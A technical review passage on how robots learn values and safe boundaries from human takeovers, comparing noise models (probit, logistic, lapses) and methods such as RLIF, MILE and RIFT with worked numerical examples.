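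Luo and colleagues simulate their overseer this way in RLIF. They compare the value of the action the expert would take with the value of the robot's action:

- If the expert's action is better by more than a set gap δ, the overseer takes over with probability p.
- Otherwise, the overseer takes over with probability 1 − p.

With their usual p of 0.95, both error rates are 5%. The threshold is the value of the expert's action minus δ, so δ has the same role as the effort cost in MILE. They found it effective to use a ratio of the values, making a takeover likely when the robot's action was worth less than 97% of the expert's. Teegavarapu and colleagues also use a step with a constant probability on each side, but their threshold applies to recent progress.

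With p = 0.95, the step model gives any takeover at a positive margin a loss of −ln(0.05), or 3.0. That is low for an accident at m = +4 but high for a borderline case at m = +0.1, where the probit loss is only 0.8. The step model therefore suits an overseer who judges precisely but sometimes slips in carrying out the decision, rather than one who is attentive but unsure about close calls.

### Learning from takeovers without a noise model

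Luo and colleagues use a step function to simulate when the overseer takes over, but they don't fit it or any other takeover curve when they train the robot. They rely only on RLIF's rewards, which are −1 for the time step just before a takeover and 0 for every other time step. They also keep the time steps under the expert's control in the data.

This can work with a noisy overseer because reinforcement learning averages over many steps. With p = 0.95, a bad action has an average reward of −0.95 and an acceptable one has −0.05. The noise narrows the gap from 1 to 0.9, but the acceptable action still has the higher average reward. More generally, the gap is 1 − γ − λ, the same factor that multiplies Φ in the four-parameter curve. If the overseer missed 40% of bad actions and took over on 40% of acceptable ones, the gap would still be 0.2, though the robot would need far more data to detect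 it. Luo and colleagues prove that with constant error rates and any p above 0.5, the best policy under these rewards always picks actions within δ of the expert's.

Two assumptions in the proof may fail in practice. The first is that the error rates are the same everywhere. If a nervous owner takes over at 30% of safe steps near glass and at 5% of safe steps elsewhere, the robot will learn to avoid glass. Averaging over more data doesn't remove this error, because the owner takes over too often near glass in all of the data.

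The other assumption is that the task goes on forever, so every policy faces the same number of steps. If a run ends when the task is done, a longer run collects more spurious penalties. Suppose a safe route takes 100 steps, and a shortcut takes 20 steps but includes one bad action. If both error rates are 5%, the safe route has an average total of 100 × −0.05 = −5. The shortcut has an average total of 19 × −0.05 − 0.95 = −1.9, so the robot would prefer the shortcut.

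Luo and colleagues tested how much the timing of takeovers matters by comparing their simulated overseer with one that took over at random. Scores in the table are averages over three levels of expert skill. A score of 100 on the walking and hopping tasks matches a reference expert, while scores on the pen task are success rates in percent.

| Simulated task | Takeovers based on value | Random takeovers |
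|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 78 | 35 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 |

Random takeovers worked surprisingly well in some cases. In the walking task with an excellent expert, they scored 107, compared with 109 for informative takeovers. This is probably because the expert's own steps rarely receive a penalty, so the robot learns to act like the expert even when the timing of takeovers carries no information. With the weakest expert in that task, random takeovers scored 19 and informative ones scored 103.

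RLIF was much less robust to an overseer with poor judgement. In the walking task, the score with the weakest expert fell from 103 to 34 when the simulated overseer judged actions with a value function learned from a very weak expert's data. This differs from a constant 5% error rate because a poor judge gets the same situations wrong every time.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm inserted a peg in all 20 trials after six rounds of training, and unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 after seven. The results suggest that a person's takeovers can be informative enough for RLIF to learn from, but they don't show that the person's errors were constant.

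### Small error rates add up

A lapse rate of 2% comes from experiments where each response is a separate trial lasting seconds, so using it as the chance of a spurious takeover at every robot step makes such takeovers much more frequent. If the robot takes ten steps a second, the owner would grab the controls for no reason about once every five seconds.

As with the probit errors earlier, the probability of at least one spurious takeover in T steps is

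1 − (1 − γ)^T

With γ = 1% and T = 100, the chance of at least one spurious takeover in a faultless run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At the 5% rate of RLIF's simulated overseer, the chance would be 92% in a faultless run of 50 steps. Pronovost and colleagues use this formula to state the noise in their tests per run, because a false stop also prevents them from seeing what the robot would have done afterwards. An engineer can reverse the formula to turn a rate per run into a rate per step. For example, a 2% chance per 100-step run corresponds to about 0.02% per step.

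Missed takeovers raise the same problem as delays. If the overseer has an independent 2% chance of missing a takeover at each step, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. A model with independent lapses at every step therefore makes a trip to the front door practically impossible and accidental takeovers nearly inevitable on a long run.

### How long an error lasts

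Both results depend on drawing a new error at every step, the assumption that Laidlaw and Dragan reject. An error could also last for a whole run, or be a permanent trait of the person. To see the difference, suppose 100 people each supervise 20 faultless runs of 100 steps, and the chance of an error is 1% each time the model draws a new one:

| The model draws a new error | Runs with a spurious takeover, out of 2,000 | People who cause them |
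|---|---|---|
| at every step | about 1,270 | all 100 |
| once per run | about 20 | about 18 |
| once per person | about 20 | about 1 |

In the last row, one person takes over needlessly in every run, perhaps because they always grab the controls when the arm passes the jar. The last two rows have the same number of spurious takeovers, so the agent can't tell them apart from the total alone. It has to know who supervised each run. It can then learn to discount one person's habit without discounting everyone else's takeovers.

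Evidence from perception experiments suggests that errors last. *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* finds that mice and humans switch between strategies that persist for tens to hundreds of trials. In one of the mouse tasks, described by the Simons Foundation (2022), the animals turned a wheel to show which side a pattern was on. Three states explained the data best: one in which the mouse performed almost perfectly and two in which it was disengaged. Supervising a robot differs from judging patterns, but an owner who looks at a phone is also likely to be disengaged for more than a tenth of a second.

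A takeover model can include such states. Suppose an attentive owner has a 1% chance per step of leaving, and an absent owner has a 5% chance per step of returning and never takes over while absent. An absence of 20 steps then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, which is a loss of 8.6. If the margin is −4 throughout, a model with independent 2% misses gives a loss of 78 for the same 20 steps, and the plain probit model gives 207. The model with states treats the absence as one unlikely event, so the steps without a takeover barely change the estimated threshold.

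Arakawa and colleagues model missing feedback in two ways. At each step the simulated trainer may give no feedback, independently of other steps, and at some point the trainer leaves for good. They also note that real people differ widely in how often they give feedback, which suggests that the chance of a missing response should vary from person to person.

Schütt and colleagues offer a less detailed remedy for errors that cluster. Their beta-binomial model lets the probability of a response vary randomly between blocks of trials, to allow for tiredness and wandering attention. Suppose an overseer makes no spurious takeovers in nine blocks out of ten, but takes over at 20% of the steps in the tenth. If errors were independent at the same average rate of 2%, the number of takeovers in a 100-step block would have a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of the actual 6.1. An agent that assumes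 independence will therefore be far too confident in what it learns from a few blocks.

The agent that needed two takeovers to doubt its own judgement is overconfident in the same way. It multiplied 41 by 41, which is correct only if the two takeovers could not share a cause. If the owner's sleeve is caught on the joystick, ten takeovers in one run are hardly better evidence than one. A takeover at the same spot the next day is much stronger evidence that the owner objects to what the robot is doing, although it could still be a habit.

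## How does the choice of model change the value function that is learned?

Under a sharp-threshold rule, takeovers show only which side of the threshold an action is on. Suppose the robot arm sometimes grazes the glass jar and sometimes smashes it, and both are below the owner's threshold. The owner takes over every time, so the record doesn't show that smashing is worse. Under a noisy model, the owner lets some grazes pass but almost no smashes, and the agent can use the difference in frequency to estimate how far apart the two are in value. This estimate depends partly on the curve the engineer has assumed.

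### From frequencies to distances

Suppose the owner takes over at 60% of grazes, 90% of hard knocks and 99.9% of smashes. To find how far each action is below the threshold, the agent runs the takeover formula backwards:

probit: distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(P)

logistic: distance = s × ln(P/(1 − P))

Here P is the takeover frequency and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The table adds two other symmetric error distributions, Laplace and Cauchy, in which large errors are more common than in the normal distribution.

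| Assumed error | Graze (60%) | Knock (90%) | Smash (99.9%) | Smash ÷ graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (probit) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 3.09 | 12 |
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | 6.91 | 17 |
| Laplace | 0.22 | 1.61 | 6.21 | 28 |
| Cauchy | 0.32 | 3.08 | 318 | 980 |

Each row has its own unit of noise, so only the last column can be compared fairly between rows. The three actions have the same order and fall on the same side of the threshold under all four curves. The curves differ in how much worse a smash is, and since the takeovers are identical, that difference comes entirely from the assumed curve.

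The ratio matters when the robot weighs risks. Suppose it can either graze the jar for certain or take a path with a 7% chance of smashing the jar and a 93% chance of an action exactly at the threshold. Under the probit model, the graze is worth −0.25 and the risky path 0.07 × −3.09 = −0.22, so the robot takes the risky path. Under the logistic model, the values are −0.41 and −0.48, so it grazes the jar.

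Missed takeovers distort the largest distances from the threshold most. If the owner misses 2% of takeovers for reasons unrelated to the margin, even a catastrophic action leads to a takeover only 98% of the time. A probit model without a lapse rate places that action only 2.05 units below the threshold, about 8 times as bad as a graze. Smashing a jar and hitting a person would look equally bad. Adding a 2% lapse rate removes this limit, but any very negative margin now fits a frequency of 98%, so the data show that the action is bad but not how bad it is.

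The largest distances also require the most data. The number of observations needed for a given precision is proportional to P(1 − P) divided by the square of the curve's slope. Under the probit model, estimating a distance with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 160 grazes, 290 knocks or 8,800 smashes, and no owner would wait for that many smashes.

### Why some noise helps

Without noise, the agent couldn't recover these distances. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies how to reconstruct a large table of numbers from a sample of yes-or-no answers, such as viewers' thumbs up or down for films. Without noise, each answer shows only whether a number is positive or negative, so very different tables can produce the same answers, even if the overall size of the numbers is known. With noise, numbers near zero produce mixed answers and large ones produce consistent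 answers, so the answers carry some information about size. Davenport and colleagues call this a "dithering" effect, after the practice of adding noise to a signal before rounding it.

The same formula for precision shows how much noise is helpful. Take an action 3 units of value below the threshold, and suppose the agent knows the probit noise scale and wants a standard error of 0.3:

| Noise scale (σ) | Takeover probability | Observations needed |
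|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9999999% | 74 million |
| 1 | 99.9% | 760 |
| 2 | 93% | 165 |
| 3 | 84% | 230 |
| 10 | 62% | 1,800 |

A very consistent or very erratic overseer therefore provides little information about size. Davenport and colleagues prove that when the noise is about as large as the numbers themselves, yes-or-no answers are almost as informative as the noisy numbers. In a test on film ratings from 1 to 5, they reduced every rating to a yes or no, and their method still did better than standard methods that used the full ratings.

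Their method assumes that a few underlying patterns explain the whole table, so it can pool answers about similar films and similar viewers and doesn't need repeated answers about the same entry. A robot is in much the same position. It rarely repeats exactly the same action in the same state, so it must rely on its value function to treat similar actions alike.

The guarantee assumes that the shape and scale of the noise are known, and it weakens exponentially as the entries grow relative to the noise. Recovering the probabilities is easier, and Davenport and colleagues prove that it requires no limit on the size of individual entries. So a model can predict takeovers accurately and still be far off about how bad the worst actions are.

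Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a simpler version of the result. A person repeatedly chooses between an option worth nothing and one with an unknown positive value. A perfectly rational person always picks the second, which reveals only that its value is positive. A Boltzmann chooser sometimes picks the first, and an agent that knows how often this happens and knows the noise parameter can calculate the value exactly.

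### What takeovers can't separate

Some ambiguities remain however much data the agent collects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest describing a source of data by the changes to the reward function that would leave the data the same. Applied to takeovers, and assuming that each action can have any margin, their approach gives this list:

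| What the agent assumes about the overseer | Changes to the margins that it could never detect |
|---|---|
| Sharp rule | any change that keeps each margin on its side of zero |
| Noise of unknown shape, the same everywhere | any change that also keeps the margins in order |
| Noise of known shape but unknown scale | multiplying every margin by the same positive number |
| Noise of known shape and scale | none |

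Skalse and colleagues point out that an ambiguity is harmless if every value function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. The scale of value is often harmless in this way, because doubling every value changes nothing if the agent only picks the action with the highest expected value. The scale does matter once the agent adds the learned values to something in other units, such as time or electricity. If one engineer fixes the noise scale σ at 1 and another at 2, the second agent will learn differences in value that are twice as large, and it will spend twice as much time or electricity to avoid the same graze. MILE's noise scale, which Korkmaz and Bıyık set by hand for each task, would have this effect if the learned values were combined with time or electricity.

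We also can't separate an overseer's standards from the effort of taking over by observing takeovers alone. In MILE's version of the jar scene, the owner's threshold of 4 was the value of their own action (7) minus the effort of taking over (3). An owner whose own action is worth 5 and who finds the controller easier to use (an effort of 1) would have the same threshold. Both would let the robot carry on with an action worth 4.5, although the first owner's own action is worth 2.5 more than the robot's and the second's only 0.5 more.

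An engineer could tell the two explanations apart by changing how much effort a takeover requires. If it required almost none, the first owner's threshold would rise to 7 and the second's to 5. Without such a change, the agent has to get a value for the effort another way, such as by asking the owner or assuming one.

### Emergency stops as inequalities

The list above treats every margin as a separate unknown. Engineers usually assume more than that, for example that value is a weighted sum of a few features, and then even a noise-free rule can reveal something about size. Larian and colleagues use this assumption in their July 2026 analysis of emergency stops. They write the reward of a run as w · F, where F lists how much of each feature the run contains and w lists the weights. In the noise-free limit, a stop means that

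w · (F of the halted run − F of the full run) ≥ 0

Each stop therefore rules out all weights on one side of a plane, and the agent keeps those that satisfy every inequality.

Suppose the only features are plates loaded and jars broken. The owner stops a run that would have loaded three more plates and broken a jar, so avoiding a broken jar is worth at least three loaded plates to the owner. The owner then lets a run continue that will load five more plates and break a jar. Under the same two-option model, avoiding a broken jar is therefore worth at most five loaded plates. These two sharp decisions put that value between three and five plates, without any data on how often the owner takes over.

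Takeover frequencies could narrow the bracket further. If the owner stops the three-plate run 88% of the time and the five-plate run 12% of the time, the two margins are equally far from zero, so a jar is worth four plates. Any symmetric curve gives the same answer because both observations are close to the threshold and on opposite sides of it. The shape of the curve matters much more when the agent extrapolates to actions far below the threshold.

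The noise-free version has two weaknesses. First, all-zero weights satisfy every inequality, and this is the same flat solution that minimizes EIL's losses. Larian and colleagues choose among the remaining weights with a max-margin method, which favors weights that satisfy the inequalities by a wide gap. Second, a single mistaken stop can rule out every nonzero choice of weights. Suppose the owner's thumb slips and stops a run that would have loaded ten plates and broken one jar. The penalty for a broken jar must now be at least ten times the value of a loaded plate and at most five times that value, which is possible only if both weights are zero.

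Larian and colleagues also prove that the inequality from a stop involves only features that appear in the run the person stopped, so a stop near the jar gives no information about the carpet. This helps explain why stops narrowed down the weights less than other feedback. In simulated grids where touching lava was by far the worst event, however, randomly chosen stops produced better behaviour than randomly chosen comparisons of two runs. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, while most pairs of runs hardly differed in their contact with it. When an algorithm chose the feedback, it needed stops from 12 grids on average to collect every available constraint, compared with 5.5 grids for demonstrations. The teacher in all these tests was simulated and never made mistakes.

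*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, a September 2026 paper, learns a reward function from preferences in two ways, with a Bradley–Terry fit and with a set of inequalities for noiseless preferences. The paper justifies including the second method by noting that the Bradley–Terry model assumes a particular type of noise.

### Maximum score: noise without a curve

The economist Charles Manski proposed a method in 1975 that tolerates slips without assuming a curve. It requires only that the overseer takes over more than half the time when the margin is negative and less than half the time when it is positive. The agent then picks the weights with the highest score. In the notation of *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025), adapted to takeovers, the score is

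score = sum over steps of y × sign(−m)

where y is +1 for a takeover and −1 for a step without one. A correct prediction adds a point and a wrong one subtracts a point.

Suppose the owner has seen each of the three kinds of run ten times, and stopped the three-plate run nine times, the five-plate run once and, by accident, the ten-plate run once. If a jar is worth between three and five plates, the sharp rule predicts 27 of the 30 decisions correctly and 3 incorrectly, for a score of 24. A value below three plates or between five and ten scores 8, and a value above ten scores −8. The accidental stop, which made the inequalities inconsistent, now adds only one wrong prediction.

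Apart from the corrections term, maximizing this score is the same as minimizing the violation count that EIL replaced with hinge losses. Maximum score keeps the count and rules out the flat solution by fixing the size of the weights. For example, *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) fixes the absolute value of the first weight at 1.

The count is still hard to optimize. *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) also notes that the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a typical probit or logistic fit. However, the method allows the noise to have any shape and to differ between situations, so it still works for an owner who judges speed well and distance badly.

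The method does not use how far a frequency is above one half. If the overseer takes over for 60% of grazes and 99.9% of smashes, both count as bad. Any information about how bad each one is comes from the assumption that value is a weighted sum, so the engineer has replaced an assumption about the overseer's errors with one about what the overseer values.

Inattention shifts the dividing line slightly. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, analyses people who sometimes consider only one of two options. In terms of takeovers, the margin is negative exactly when the takeover probability exceeds

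1/2 + (rate of spurious takeovers − rate of missed takeovers)/2

With 2% missed takeovers and no spurious ones, the line moves from 0.50 to 0.49, which would rarely change a conclusion. The same 2% caps every distance in the probit model. A large imbalance between missed and spurious takeovers does matter. If the owner is out of the room 40% of the time, the line drops to 0.30. An action that the owner would stop 70% of the time when present then leads to a takeover only 42% of the time. That is above 0.30, but ordinary maximum score would call the action acceptable because it still uses 0.50.

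Komarova also shows that the simple dividing line applies only to choices between two options. With three or more options, limited attention can make the same choice frequencies compatible with opposite rankings. An agent would face this harder problem if it modeled the overseer as choosing among not taking over and several different corrections.

Another approach estimates the curve along with the values. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does this for language models that learn from people's choices between two answers. For each candidate policy, one of his methods finds the rising curve that best fits the choices, given the values the policy implies. It then keeps the policy with the best fit. The choices can't determine the scale of the values when the curve is unknown, but Kallus doesn't need the scale because he limits how far the new policy may depart from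 the old one.

Comparisons can show the relative sizes of gaps in value even when the curve relating those gaps to choice probabilities is unknown. If people prefer answer A to B exactly as often as they prefer B to C, the two gaps must be equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. This method doesn't work for takeovers with a fixed threshold, because each action is compared only with that threshold. It would probably work better where the alternative to the robot's action varies, as it does in MILE.

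### When the model of the overseer is wrong

A real overseer won't follow any of these formulas exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a logistic model fitted to data that don't follow a logistic model converges to the closest logistic model. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the comparisons in the data. The fitted model therefore depends on which comparisons the data contain.

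The learned values also depend on which actions the robot has taken. Suppose the owner follows a probit model with σ = 1, and the robot fits a logistic model in which the margin is some weight times the true margin. If the robot has only grazed jars, the best weight is 0.41/0.25, or 1.60. If it has only smashed them, the best weight is 6.91/3.09, or 2.24. The owner therefore appears to care 40% more in the second case, even though their values are the same. A robot that has only grazed jars would also expect the owner to let 0.7% of smashes pass, seven times the true rate.

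Several theoretical results address how much error a wrong model can cause. They mostly concern demonstrations, where the person performs the task, so they apply to takeovers only by analogy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares a model in which the person always acts optimally with the Boltzmann model. The optimal model is not robust to any misspecification, while the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds, meaning that the learned reward still leads to the right behaviour. This favours noisy models over sharp ones. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

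*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a worst case and a reassuring one. In the worst case, the true person differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model in every situation, but the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who behaves as assumed except in a tiny window around the actions in the data. For some reward values, this person is a billion times as likely to choose an action inside the window. The window is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but all the data lie inside it.

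This construction requires a continuous range of actions, but a takeover decision has only two outcomes. A milder version can still occur when the overseer fails to take over at a very bad margin. A probit model without a lapse rate predicts nearly all decisions there correctly, yet a single such failure can change the learned value a lot.

The reassuring result of Hong and colleagues is a linear bound:

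expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true person and the model

The bound holds if, for both the true person and the model, the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward by at least c everywhere as a function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that raising an option's reward never makes the person less likely to choose it. When the bound holds, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

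This bound's usefulness for takeovers depends on c. In a logistic model with s = 1 where the margin of one action is the only unknown, a takeover probability that can range from 10% to 90% gives c = 0.09 and a factor 2/c of about 22. If the range is 0.1% to 99.9%, the factor is about 2,000. The bound is therefore weakest when catastrophic actions are possible. Adding a lapse rate violates the condition, because the logarithm of the probability flattens out instead of continuing to curve downward. Under a sharp rule, the bound is uninformative if the person can err, because the divergence is infinite.

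In experiments, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They simulated people who underestimated randomness, planned only for the short term or were still learning the task. They also trained a network to imitate ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and treated it as the true person. As the assumed model moved closer to this network, the estimate of the reward improved steadily. The unknown reward in these tasks was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there was much less room for error than in learning a full value function.

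Chan and colleagues found a more worrying result with larger biases. They simulated people with various systematic biases in small random worlds and had an agent infer the reward from their behaviour. When the agent assumed Boltzmann choice by default, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because they didn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. The Boltzmann model implied that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one.

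This doesn't contradict the linear bound, since a strong bias is a large error in the model. An overseer could have the same bias. An owner who thinks only one second ahead will let the arm begin a swing that would hit the jar in three seconds, and a Boltzmann model would treat the start of the swing as acceptable. A sharp-threshold rule would make the same mistake, so the finding is a reason to account for systematic bias, not to remove the noise.

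Chan and colleagues also found that when the agent assumed the right type of bias, it often did much better than with the Boltzmann default, even if it got the strength wrong. It did better, too, when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness for a short-sighted person. The people were simulated, but the result suggests that roughly allowing for an overseer's delay or limited foresight could improve the learned values more than carefully choosing between probit and logistic curves.

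## How does the choice of model change the region the agent treats as allowed?

Many robots need only a boundary between what the overseer accepts and what the overseer will stop, not a measure of how bad each action is. They can act freely on the acceptable side. McPherson and colleagues estimate such a boundary for people supervising teams of simulated vehicles. A vehicle that used this estimate could turn away before its supervisor becomes alarmed and prevent a needless intervention.

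### Safety as the supervisor pictures it

McPherson and colleagues measure safety as a distance. The value V of a state is the closest the vehicle would come to the obstacle from then on, given the best possible steering and the worst possible disturbances. A negative value means that even the best steering can't guarantee avoiding a collision.

Their vehicle moves at a constant speed of 3 and turns at a rate of at most 1, so its tightest turn has a radius of 3. Suppose it heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle of radius 1, with no disturbances. If it turns as hard as it can at a distance d from the centre, it clears the obstacle by

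V = √(d² + 3²) − 3 − 1

V is zero at d = 2.65, the last point at which the vehicle can still escape. If the supervisor believes that the vehicle turns at a rate of only 0.75, they imagine a turn with a radius of 4, and their own version of V reaches zero at d = 3. They take over there, although the vehicle could still have cleared the obstacle by 0.24.

Supervisors may also want some extra room, so in the model they take over when the value they perceive falls to a threshold μ instead of zero. (The paper calls μ a margin, but this report uses "margin" for V − μ.) A normally distributed error with standard deviation σ shifts the point of takeover up or down. If one error lasts for a whole approach, the chance that the supervisor has taken over by the time the value falls to v is Φ((μ − v)/σ). This is the probit formula applied once per approach, so using more time steps doesn't add takeovers.

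Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the group didn't use a Boltzmann model. If people chose among possible takeover points and favored those with higher value, the most likely takeover would be the earliest one, as far from the obstacle as possible. That objection applies to a choice among places, but not to the two-option model, where the person compares taking over with letting the vehicle continue and a takeover becomes more likely as the vehicle gets closer to the obstacle.

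### Fitting the boundary

The fit is simple once the agent has a value function. The estimated threshold is the mean of the values at which takeovers occurred, and the estimated σ² is their variance:

μ = (V₁ + … + Vₚ)/p

σ² = ((V₁ − μ)² + … + (Vₚ − μ)²)/p

The agent doesn't know how the supervisor thinks the vehicle moves, so McPherson and colleagues computed a library of value functions for maximum turning rates between 0 and 3. They repeated the fit with each value function and kept the one that gave the highest likelihood.

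At the best-fitting μ and σ, that likelihood depends only on σ and rises as σ falls, so the procedure picks the turning rate that makes the takeover values most alike. If the candidates were not limited to the library, the procedure would choose a function that gave every state the same value, because its spread would be zero. EIL's hinge losses have the same weakness. The library largely prevents this problem because its candidates are all distances to the same obstacle.

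### Fewer needless takeovers

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 12 people aged 18 to 29. Each participant drove a simulated vehicle for a minute to get used to how it moved. They then watched vehicles drive toward obstacles and chose where to intervene. These choices were the data for the fit.

In the final phase, participants supervised teams of vehicles crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A vehicle had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle, and the participant had to judge from its motion whether to remove the obstacle. Participants lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash. Each time they removed one, a new obstacle appeared elsewhere, so they couldn't just clear the whole screen.

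Each participant supervised three kinds of team. "Standard" vehicles turned away at the boundary calculated from their true turning ability. "Learned" vehicles used the boundary fitted to that participant, and "conservative" vehicles treated every obstacle as twice its real size. A takeover counted as needless if the nearby vehicles had detected the obstacle and would have avoided it.

| Team | Needless takeovers per trial | Relative to standard | Predicted from the earlier takeovers |
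|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

The reduction from the standard team to the learned team was statistically significant (p = 0.0328). The conservative team also did better than the standard one and did not differ significantly from the learned team. Participants had no clear preference between the conservative and learned teams, and they did not trust the learned team significantly more than the standard one. So the study supports keeping further from obstacles than physics requires, but it doesn't show that a personal boundary is better than a generous one for everybody. The personal boundary allowed shorter detours for 9 of the 11 participants who remained after McPherson and colleagues excluded anyone whose fitted boundary allowed truly unsafe states.

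The last column tests the noise assumption. If supervisors followed a sharp rule and the fit were perfect, the learned team would have had no needless takeovers. With symmetric noise, half of all takeovers happen before the vehicle reaches the fitted threshold, so turning away at the threshold prevents only the other half. The observed result was close to this prediction, but any symmetric error would lead to the same prediction, so the result isn't evidence for the normal curve in particular.

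The vehicle can prevent more takeovers by turning away earlier. McPherson and colleagues calculate that a boundary at μ + 2σ would avoid over 97% of the takeover points, but they didn't test it. They predict that needless takeovers would fall to about 0.3 per trial. The real number would probably be higher, because their prediction for the conservative team was too optimistic.

### A late takeover can move the boundary either way

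Suppose a supervisor has taken over four times, at values of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The estimated threshold is 1.00 and the spread (σ) is 0.07. An agent that limits the chance of a takeover to 5% per approach stays 1.645σ above the threshold, at 1.12.

On the fifth approach the supervisor is distracted and takes over at 0.2. The estimated threshold drops to 0.84 and the spread rises to 0.33. The supervisor now appears more lenient, but the agent's boundary moves further from the obstacle, to 0.84 + 1.645 × 0.33 = 1.38. The late takeover would move the boundary closer only if the agent's margin above the threshold were less than 0.63 spreads, which corresponds to tolerating takeovers on more than about 27% of approaches.

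A sharp-threshold agent has no spread to adjust. It could place the boundary at the highest value at which the supervisor has ever taken over, on the principle that every takeover was justified. Or it could place it at the lowest, on the principle that whatever the supervisor let pass was acceptable. The last column replaces the late takeover with an early one, at a value of 2.0:

| Where the agent draws the boundary | Four takeovers | With a late one at 0.2 | With an early one at 2.0 |
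|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Mean plus 1.645 spreads | 1.12 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| Highest takeover value | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Lowest takeover value | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Using the lowest value is dangerous, because if the supervisor is distracted once and takes over late, the agent permanently treats the region near the obstacle as allowed. Using the highest value protects against late takeovers, but a single nervous, early takeover rules out a lot of harmless space. Using the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations makes the agent more cautious after either mistake. That is sensible when the agent doesn't know what the supervisor wants, but after a late takeover it becomes cautious for the wrong reason, because it now expects the supervisor to sometimes step in unusually early.

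Four takeovers are too few to estimate the mean and spread precisely, so 1.12 is also too close for a true 5% rate. The standard small-sample correction moves the boundary to 1.21.

The estimator also does not use approaches that end without a takeover. This mattered little in the study, because the vehicle kept driving at the obstacle until the participant stepped in. In ordinary supervision, many vehicles turn away by themselves. Suppose the data included the four takeovers and four more approaches in which the vehicle came as close as 0.9 and the supervisor did nothing. The estimated threshold would still be 1.00. Fitting a normal model to all eight approaches gives a threshold of 0.90, with a spread of 0.12.

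An agent that stays away from its estimated boundary soon stops receiving the data it needs to correct that estimate. Scobee acknowledges that the method learns about the supervisor's limits only when things are going badly. An overly cautious boundary may therefore never be corrected unless the agent also treats approaches that draw no intervention as evidence.

### The geometry of avoiding takeovers

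A boundary on states doesn't specify which actions the robot should take inside it. Pronovost and colleagues study this choice of actions for whole policies, with an overseer who can only press an emergency stop. They describe a policy by how often it produces each pair of state and action, giving less weight to later steps. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, so averaging the frequencies of two policies always gives frequencies that some policy can achieve.

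If φ(s, a) is the chance that the overseer stops action a in state s, the takeover rate of a policy is

sum over all s and a of frequency(s, a) × φ(s, a)

Because this sum is linear in the frequencies, the policies with the lowest takeover rate always form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a whole side. For a spacecraft with three basic behaviours, hovering, landing and crashing, the achievable behaviours form a triangle with one of these at each corner. If the overseer stops only crashes, the lowest rate is zero, and the policies that achieve it lie along the edge between hovering and landing, so the takeovers don't favour either of those behaviours over the other.

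The face is smaller when the overseer is more demanding. If the overseer stops everything except the single best action, the face shrinks to one corner, and avoiding takeovers is enough to learn the task. An overseer who stops only one bad action in one state allows almost every policy, including many useless ones.

Pronovost and colleagues show that when some policy is never stopped, the face corresponds to a list of allowed actions in each state. This list is shorter than the list of actions the overseer lets pass. For example, a fast swing of the robot arm might begin well away from the jar and provoke no reaction, but if the arm can't brake in time, the swing is outside the allowed region because no later action can prevent a takeover.

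### RIFT: using an earlier policy to choose

The method that taught Pronovost and colleagues' spacecraft to land, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), chooses within the allowed region by staying close to a prior policy, usually one learned by imitating demonstrations. RIFT minimizes

takeover rate + ω × (departure from the prior policy)

where the departure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy's action probabilities and the prior's. The weight ω sets how much the prior counts. As ω shrinks to zero, and provided that some policy is never stopped, RIFT picks the takeover-free policy closest to the prior. RLIF, which serves as the baseline, has no such preference. In the same limit it picks the most random behaviour that avoids takeovers.

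Even without a takeover-free policy, RIFT guarantees that for any positive ω, the exact solution has a lower takeover rate than the prior, unless the prior's rate was already the lowest possible. The guarantee doesn't cover success at the task. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains more than one behaviour, every rule for choosing among them is wrong for some reward function. The prior helps only if it contains information about the task that the takeovers lack, and only as much as that information does.

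### When no policy is free of takeovers

Under a probit or logistic model, every action has some chance of a takeover, however large its margin. No policy is then completely free of takeovers, so the results that assume such a policy exists no longer apply as stated. The policies with the lowest takeover rate still form a face, but it can be much smaller.

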